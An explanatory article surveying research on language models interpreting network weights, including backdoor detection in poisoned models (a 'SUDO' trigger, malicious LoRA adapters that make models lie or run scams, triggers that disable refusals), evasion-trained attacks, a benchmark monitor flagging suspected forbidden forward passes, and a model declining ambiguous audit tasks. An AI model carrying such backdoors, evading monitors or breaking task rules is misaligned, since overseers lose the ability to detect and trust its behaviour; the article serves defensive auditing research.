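Takehi and colleagues trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and the 1981 Atari game Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out moves and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of each network and asked which game the network played. Astra had to answer in a single reply, without tools or a list of candidates, and it named all four games correctly.

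The prompt gave Astra some help because, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out, it labels the input channels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Five channels on 100 squares make 500 inputs. Each input connects to 32 neurons, so the first layer has 16,000 of the network's roughly 17,000 weights. Almost every weight Astra read was therefore tied to a known kind of object on a known square.

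Other results in the post were mixed. According to Kundu, Astra correctly identified which of three image generators draws circles, squares or triangles, but it drew the shapes as outlines, while the generators fill them in. In four attempts, Astra failed to identify from the weights which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). It then succeeded for all three pairs of models when it had access to their attention patterns on prompts it had written. When Kundu repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, it picked the sycophantic version from the weights in all six runs, but it could analyse the weights with Python and had the models' embedding matrix and vocabulary.

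### The same test on a laptop

The prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the game test. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes doing so with a 17 GB file of the model in LM Studio.

| Game | Answer | Time | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Correct | 46 minutes | 72% |
| Breakout | Correct | 52 minutes | 88% |
| Pong | Correct | 65 minutes | 75% |
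| Freeway | Unfinished when he published the post | – | – |

LM Studio's default context of 8,192 tokens was too short for the prompt. With Claude's tokeniser, Kundu measured 4.6 tokens per weight written to three decimals. At that rate, 17,000 weights take almost 80,000 tokens, which would need about 5 GB of cache on top of the 17 GB file. Writing each weight as a whole number of thousandths reduced the token count by 43% at the same precision.

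### The Turing Institute's replication

Three correct answers in single runs could be luck. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London ran the test many more times and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They started the day after the MIT post appeared and took three days, so they call their findings preliminary.

They also ran a control in which they shuffled the weights within each matrix, keeping its shape and numbers but making their arrangement random. If a reader still names the right game, it must be using something other than the arrangement, such as the prompt or its knowledge of popular games.

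| Reader | Correct on the real weights | Correct on shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | Chance level |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | Chance level |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 11 of 12 | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, games and shapes | 11 of 28 | 4 of 14 |

Astra and Claude clearly used the weights. DeepSeek probably guessed, since it answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

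Qwen3.8-27B got some information from the weights, but not reliably. It named Breakout correctly in 15 of 33 runs, Pac-Man in 14, Freeway in 12 and Pong in 9. At those rates, the chance of getting Breakout, Pac-Man and Pong all right in one run each is about 5%, so Willison was probably lucky, unless his settings suited the task better. Taking the most common answer from several runs would help with Breakout and Pac-Man but fail for Pong, because Qwen gave one particular wrong answer 10 times, more often than the correct one.

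### A map of the board in the first layer

Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models mostly read the input layer. That layer is enough because its large weights mark where each kind of object appeared during training. A weight in that layer has a gradient of zero whenever its input is zero, so if a kind of object never appears on a square, the weights for that input keep their small initial values.

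In a blog post, Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn these weights into a picture. The following version assumes that `W1` has one row per input, ordered by square and then by the five channels within each square.

```python
maps = W1.norm(dim=1).reshape(10, 10, 5)   # row, column, channel
print(maps[:, :, 0])                       # where the agent has been
```

The agent's map contains a horizontal line for the Breakout paddle, a vertical line for the Pong paddle and a maze for Pac-Man. A person can recognise the games from the map at a glance.

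To find out whether Astra reads more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games and asked Astra about each one three times. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to one of nine holes and hits a mole by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network with less training used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt.

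In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the descent and the moving hazards correctly but never noticed that the ship fires them, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. In the third game, the player moves along the middle row and shoots up or down. Astra inferred the shooting in one run, reasoning that "up" and "down" must do something because they had strong weights and the player never left its row. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

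Astra thus recovered positions reliably but rules only occasionally. The rules depend on how the later layers combine inputs, which the map does not show.

In a separate experiment, the language model Astra wrote a Breakout network that uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude to translate the network into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network is a short list of rules written as weights, so recovering the rules is much easier than explaining a trained network, in which nearly every weight is non-zero.

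### Poisoned models and missing triggers

The MIT post suggested that weight reading could help people audit models without running them. An auditor might look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of the models so that the keyword "SUDO" in angle brackets made them write gibberish. The reader was given the files of two models, told that one was poisoned, and had to pick it without running code.

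| Test | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Malicious or harmless adapter | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor or harmless adapter | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings | Chance level |

The adapters are LoRA additions to Qwen3.5-0.8B. The malicious ones make the model lie or run a scam, and the harmless ones make it sound gloomy or talk as if to a child.

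Guessing would give at least 7 of 10 correct about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence. It would give at least 23 of 32 only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent, but the 32 tests reused the same four adapters. A superficial difference between those adapters could have produced many of the correct answers. The perfect score came from one pair of models, so it shows that Astra was consistent but not that it would recognise ten different poisoned models.

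Astra's explanations were wrong even when its choice was right. In the model poisoned throughout training, it found that a few special tokens had trained embeddings, although these tokens hardly ever occur in normal text, and it mistook them for the trigger. These embeddings had probably been trained by the gibberish, which the researchers drew at random from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra mostly concluded that the attack makes the model stop early. It did not identify the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any run.

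A real auditor would also have a harder task than this, because someone who downloads a suspicious model rarely has a matching clean model to compare it with, or knows that exactly one of two models is bad.

### Frogs in satellite photographs

Image networks have no channel labels that reveal the subject. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a November 2026 preprint, Claude Opus 5.5 read, without tools, image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. It received every weight but no class names. Most tests were run only once.

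Claude often calculated well. Two of the networks had learned Japanese characters from grey images, and Claude correctly concluded that the images were grey, although the prompt described them as colour images. Each image had the same values copied into its red, green and blue channels. Identical inputs produce identical gradients, so training cannot change the differences between the three channels' weights. Under PyTorch's default settings, these differences start at no more than 0.385, and Claude checked that none exceeded this limit. This check was weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed just below the limit.

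Claude then named the wrong dataset. It answered MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, with 80% to 85% confidence. For the food networks, it answered CIFAR-10, a famous set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animals. Claude had correctly connected a "dark green" feature to output 4, but it called that output "frog" when the real class was trees.

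The most informative control used a network that really had learned CIFAR-10. In the usual order of the dataset's ten classes, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. The experimenter moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which renumbers the outputs without changing what the network can do. Claude used the weights to find the vehicle group at its new positions. It then named the classes from memory, using the usual order, so its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

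### Controls against guessing

A correct answer is evidence of reading the weights only if a guess would probably have been wrong. Several changes to a test help distinguish reading from guessing.

| Change | What stays the same | What a real reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the values within each matrix | Shapes and values | Lose the answer and its confidence |
| Reorder the hidden neurons | The network's function | Give the same answer |
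| Reorder the outputs | The function, under new numbers | Move the class names too |
| Use an untrained network | Architecture and prompt | Recognise that it is untrained |
| Give all networks the same shape and prompt | The weights | Still tell the networks apart |

The first two changes take a few lines. As before, each row of a matrix belongs to one input.

```python
def shuffle(W):
    return W.flatten()[torch.randperm(W.numel())].reshape(W.shape)

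p = torch.randperm(W1.shape[1])
W1_new, b1_new, W2_new = W1[:, p], b1[p], W2[p]   # same function
```

Shuffling the weights shows whether their arrangement matters, but it destroys the simple patterns along with the complicated ones. A reader that uses only the map in the first layer fails on shuffled weights, and so does one that uses the whole network. Shuffling only the later layers would distinguish these two readers. If a reader still identifies the game, the later layers contributed nothing to its answer.

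A network's shape can suggest what it was trained to do. Kundu padded networks for four standard control problems to a common size of eight inputs and four outputs, which is also the natural size of LunarLander. A second design used ten inputs and five outputs. In 47 of 56 runs, Claude named the benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network. On networks trained on text, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, regardless of the correct language. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

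The networks in Kundu's Atari test read the game console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial order, so Claude had no map of the board to work from. It still identified three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts. But published lists show which byte stores each object's position in many Atari games, so Claude may have relied on its memory of these lists as well as on the weights.

### Calculation matters more than access

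In the November preprint *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage instead of using famous datasets, and trained networks to predict death within a month. Some of the simulated datasets contained a planted relationship. In one, risk rose once an invented laboratory value exceeded 6. In another, it rose only when two such values were both high. The values had no medical meaning, so general knowledge could not help identify the relationships.

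Astra had to write a simple formula that imitated the network. Astra passed if the planted effect in its formula had the right direction and at least half the strength it had in the network.

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
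| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra worked out the function of the smallest networks from their weights. Liu and Yang tested this on two networks by reordering the hidden units and reversing the signs of half the units, with matching changes in the next layer to keep the function the same. Astra reported the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. In larger networks, it could not finish the calculation by hand, so it described the network's behaviour around one average patient. That description was accurate near the average patient, but Astra applied it to everyone.

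The calculator, which ran short Python programs, solved this problem. Astra then did as well without access to the weights, when it could only enter patient data and see the predicted risk. In all six runs, with either kind of access, it also detected a group of patients whose deaths were missing from the training data. An ordinary script without a language model performed this audit as well as the other GPT models.

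Predictions were enough because these networks have at most 20 inputs with known ranges, so a program can try the relevant combinations. The planted effects also apply to many patients. Ordinary trial inputs, however, would almost never set off a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks because the questions had no unique answer. When told to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. Counting the earlier refusals as an inability to read weights would underestimate the model.

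### WeightBench's 42 tasks

*WeightBench* covers more kinds of task under uniform rules. Agents may analyse weights with NumPy, a Python library for calculations, but may not run the network unless a task allows a limited number of tests. A monitoring program looks for forbidden forward passes by tracking how the agent multiplies the weights. The benchmark also reorders or rotates the networks' hidden dimensions, so an agent cannot benefit from having memorised where a known weight is stored.

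Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 D) × (1 − 0.1 u) × (1 − 0.1 c)

Here D is the loss of other abilities, u is the size of the edit and c is the share of the computing budget used. For example, suppose a repair has a gain of 0.6, lowers the score on another test by 5 percentage points, uses its whole edit budget and needs no test runs. Its score is 0.6 × 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.48. In tasks that only involve reading, the gain is accuracy and there is no penalty for edits.

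| Type of task | Number | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.57 on nine tasks |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 6 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
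| Compression without data | 8 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Agents can solve some of the reading tasks with standard calculations, including finding known attention structures and identifying the concept that fine-tuning taught. The strong reading score is therefore closer to Liu and Yang's calculator condition than to the game test. The weakest result for practical auditing is in the third row, where the Claude models did no better than guessing at telling whether a network lacks an ability or has one that a fault is blocking.

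The scores are also provisional. Each model had only one or two attempts per task, and a run that the monitoring program flags counts as zero until a person reviews it. No one had reviewed the flagged runs at the time of the preprint. The program flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 13 of DeepSeek's 42, so some low scores may reflect suspected rule-breaking rather than poor analysis.

### The difference between two checkpoints

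A person with a model from before and after fine-tuning has an easier task. Subtracting one set of weights from the other removes everything that training left alone:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

For an input x, the fine-tuned matrix gives W_before x + ΔW x, so ΔW x is what fine-tuning added to this matrix's output.

Singular value decomposition splits the difference into rank-one parts, in order of size:

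ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

All the u and v vectors have length 1. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the v vectors. The part with the largest σ gives the main direction of change and adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to the output.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the second matrix of the small network in the first section from rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) to (3.6, 1.8) and (0, 2). The difference has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), which is a single part with σ₁ = 1, u₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The input (0.6, 0.8) now gives a first output that is 1 higher. The input (0.8, −0.6) gives the same output as before, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

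For real matrices, the following code calculates the parts and the share of the total squared change that each of the first five accounts for.

```python
D = after.float() - before.float()
U, S, Vt = torch.linalg.svd(D, full_matrices=False)
print((S**2 / (S**2).sum())[:5])
```

A rank-one LoRA has one part per matrix. Full fine-tuning usually spreads the change over many, and rounding to bfloat16 adds small random ones.

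### Watching the main directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to detect backdoors. The method takes the u with the 20 largest singular values from each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from its down-projection, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. A program runs ordinary conversations through the model and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The program then flags any later text that produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction.

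The rate of false alarms falls as the program processes more normal text. After n comparable texts, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value on a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. For t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 texts. Fewer can be enough in practice, since one unusual text often falls outside several ranges at once.

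They tested nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a trigger stops the model from refusing harmful requests. In eight of them, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with the trigger, and fewer than 1% of normal texts. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the answers to such prompts, although the paper's introduction claims the higher range for all nine. The trigger words for that kind included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already included the backdoor's signal. The method worked much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

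They also ran a million conversations through each of the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected the most extreme texts for every direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what these texts had in common. Emoji appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions in Qwen, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

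The method predicted Qwen's habit, but it would have ranked OLMo and Llama in the wrong order. It also missed some topics, such as political content, which makes up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but appears in none of the model's directions. Finding no direction for a topic is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning didn't cover it.

The method, which Zhong and Raghunathan call data-free, needs no data to calculate the directions, but someone has to run texts through the model to learn what a direction means. They acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot find a backdoor if none of the texts contains the trigger.

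### A model that describes its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to report what fine-tuning had taught them. They made 4,760 small fine-tunings of the same model. Each taught it to bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message started with a code whose first three digits were correct. They then trained a single LoRA, the reporting adapter, on 4,660 of these fine-tunings so that, combined with any of them, it would make the model name the hidden topic when asked, "What topic were you trained on?"

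On the 100 fine-tunings kept for testing, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Reporting adapter | 4.76 |

The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no triggers of that kind. Its clearest advantage over ordinary testing is that it can expose a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows the trigger.

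However, the adapters do much worse on kinds of change they weren't trained to report. A second adapter, trained to report the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics. The first adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. Someone who suspects an unknown change would first have to train an adapter on the right kind of change, which takes thousands of fine-tunings.

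The method also relies on running the altered model, which produces the report. Goel and colleagues do not know whether the adapter interprets the changed weights or the activations they cause.

### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, an October 2026 preprint, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a separate reader that is never given a base model. The reader is Qwen 2.5 3B, and it reads tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights. A learned matrix converts each row of weights into one vector the same size as the language model's token vectors, and an added label identifies the matrix the row came from.

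They first tried to teach the reader to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass. Its accuracy stopped at 45%, the same as a shortcut that ignores the MLP's weights and uses only the residual stream. When the reader did only the matrix multiplications, one at a time, and ordinary code did the rest, it predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy. As in Liu and Yang's experiments, the obstacle was chaining the steps.

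The audit used a reader trained on about 4,400 networks to answer 17 fixed questions about a network's weights. Some of the training networks had harmless defects, such as dead neurons or oversized attention weights, but none had a backdoor. The suspicion score used in the test combined the reader's answers to 13 of the questions.

The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the reader with a simple formula based on the attention layer's value and output matrices.

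| Attack | Simple formula | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first token | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade simple formulas | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger at the last token | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The reader's advantage is that it still works when the attack changes. In a separate test with only the first kind of attack, it scored 0.93, which Kabra and colleagues compare with 0.75 for the best simple formula. But in the table, the formula also scores 0.93 on that kind of attack, so the headline comparison overstates the reader's advantage.

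Even 0.93 would be too low for screening downloads. At the threshold where the reader caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, it would flag 94 of them and 1,980 clean models, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

Size is the larger obstacle. iter.ca's informal note *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* uses Llama-3.1-8B as an example. The model's context holds 131,072 tokens, so even with 4,096 weights packed into each token, only 537 million of its eight billion weights would fit, or 6.7%. Training examples are also scarce, because nobody has a collection of large models with complete and correct explanations.

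### Where running the model remains necessary

The reporting adapter showed that reading weights can raise suspicions about behavior that ordinary test prompts would miss, but reading has not revealed the triggers for that behavior. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, and in five models these adapters failed on all 100 tests. Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so can be extremely hard.

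A three-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities, so the obvious solution is to run the model on all of them. Trying every sequence of five tokens from Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary would take about 10²⁷ runs. Clues from the weights could shorten such a search. For example, the special tokens that Astra noticed in the poisoned model make a short list of candidates. Running the model on them would have taken minutes and could have exposed Astra's mistake.

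Running the network is also the only way to confirm that a direction in ΔW causes a behaviour. The next lines of code remove the main direction from the fine-tuned matrix.

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    after -= (S[0] * torch.outer(U[:, 0], Vt[0])).to(after.dtype)
```

If removing the direction stops the behaviour, but removing a random rank-one part of the same size does not, the direction is probably part of the cause. For a backdoor, this test only works once someone has found an input that triggers the backdoor.
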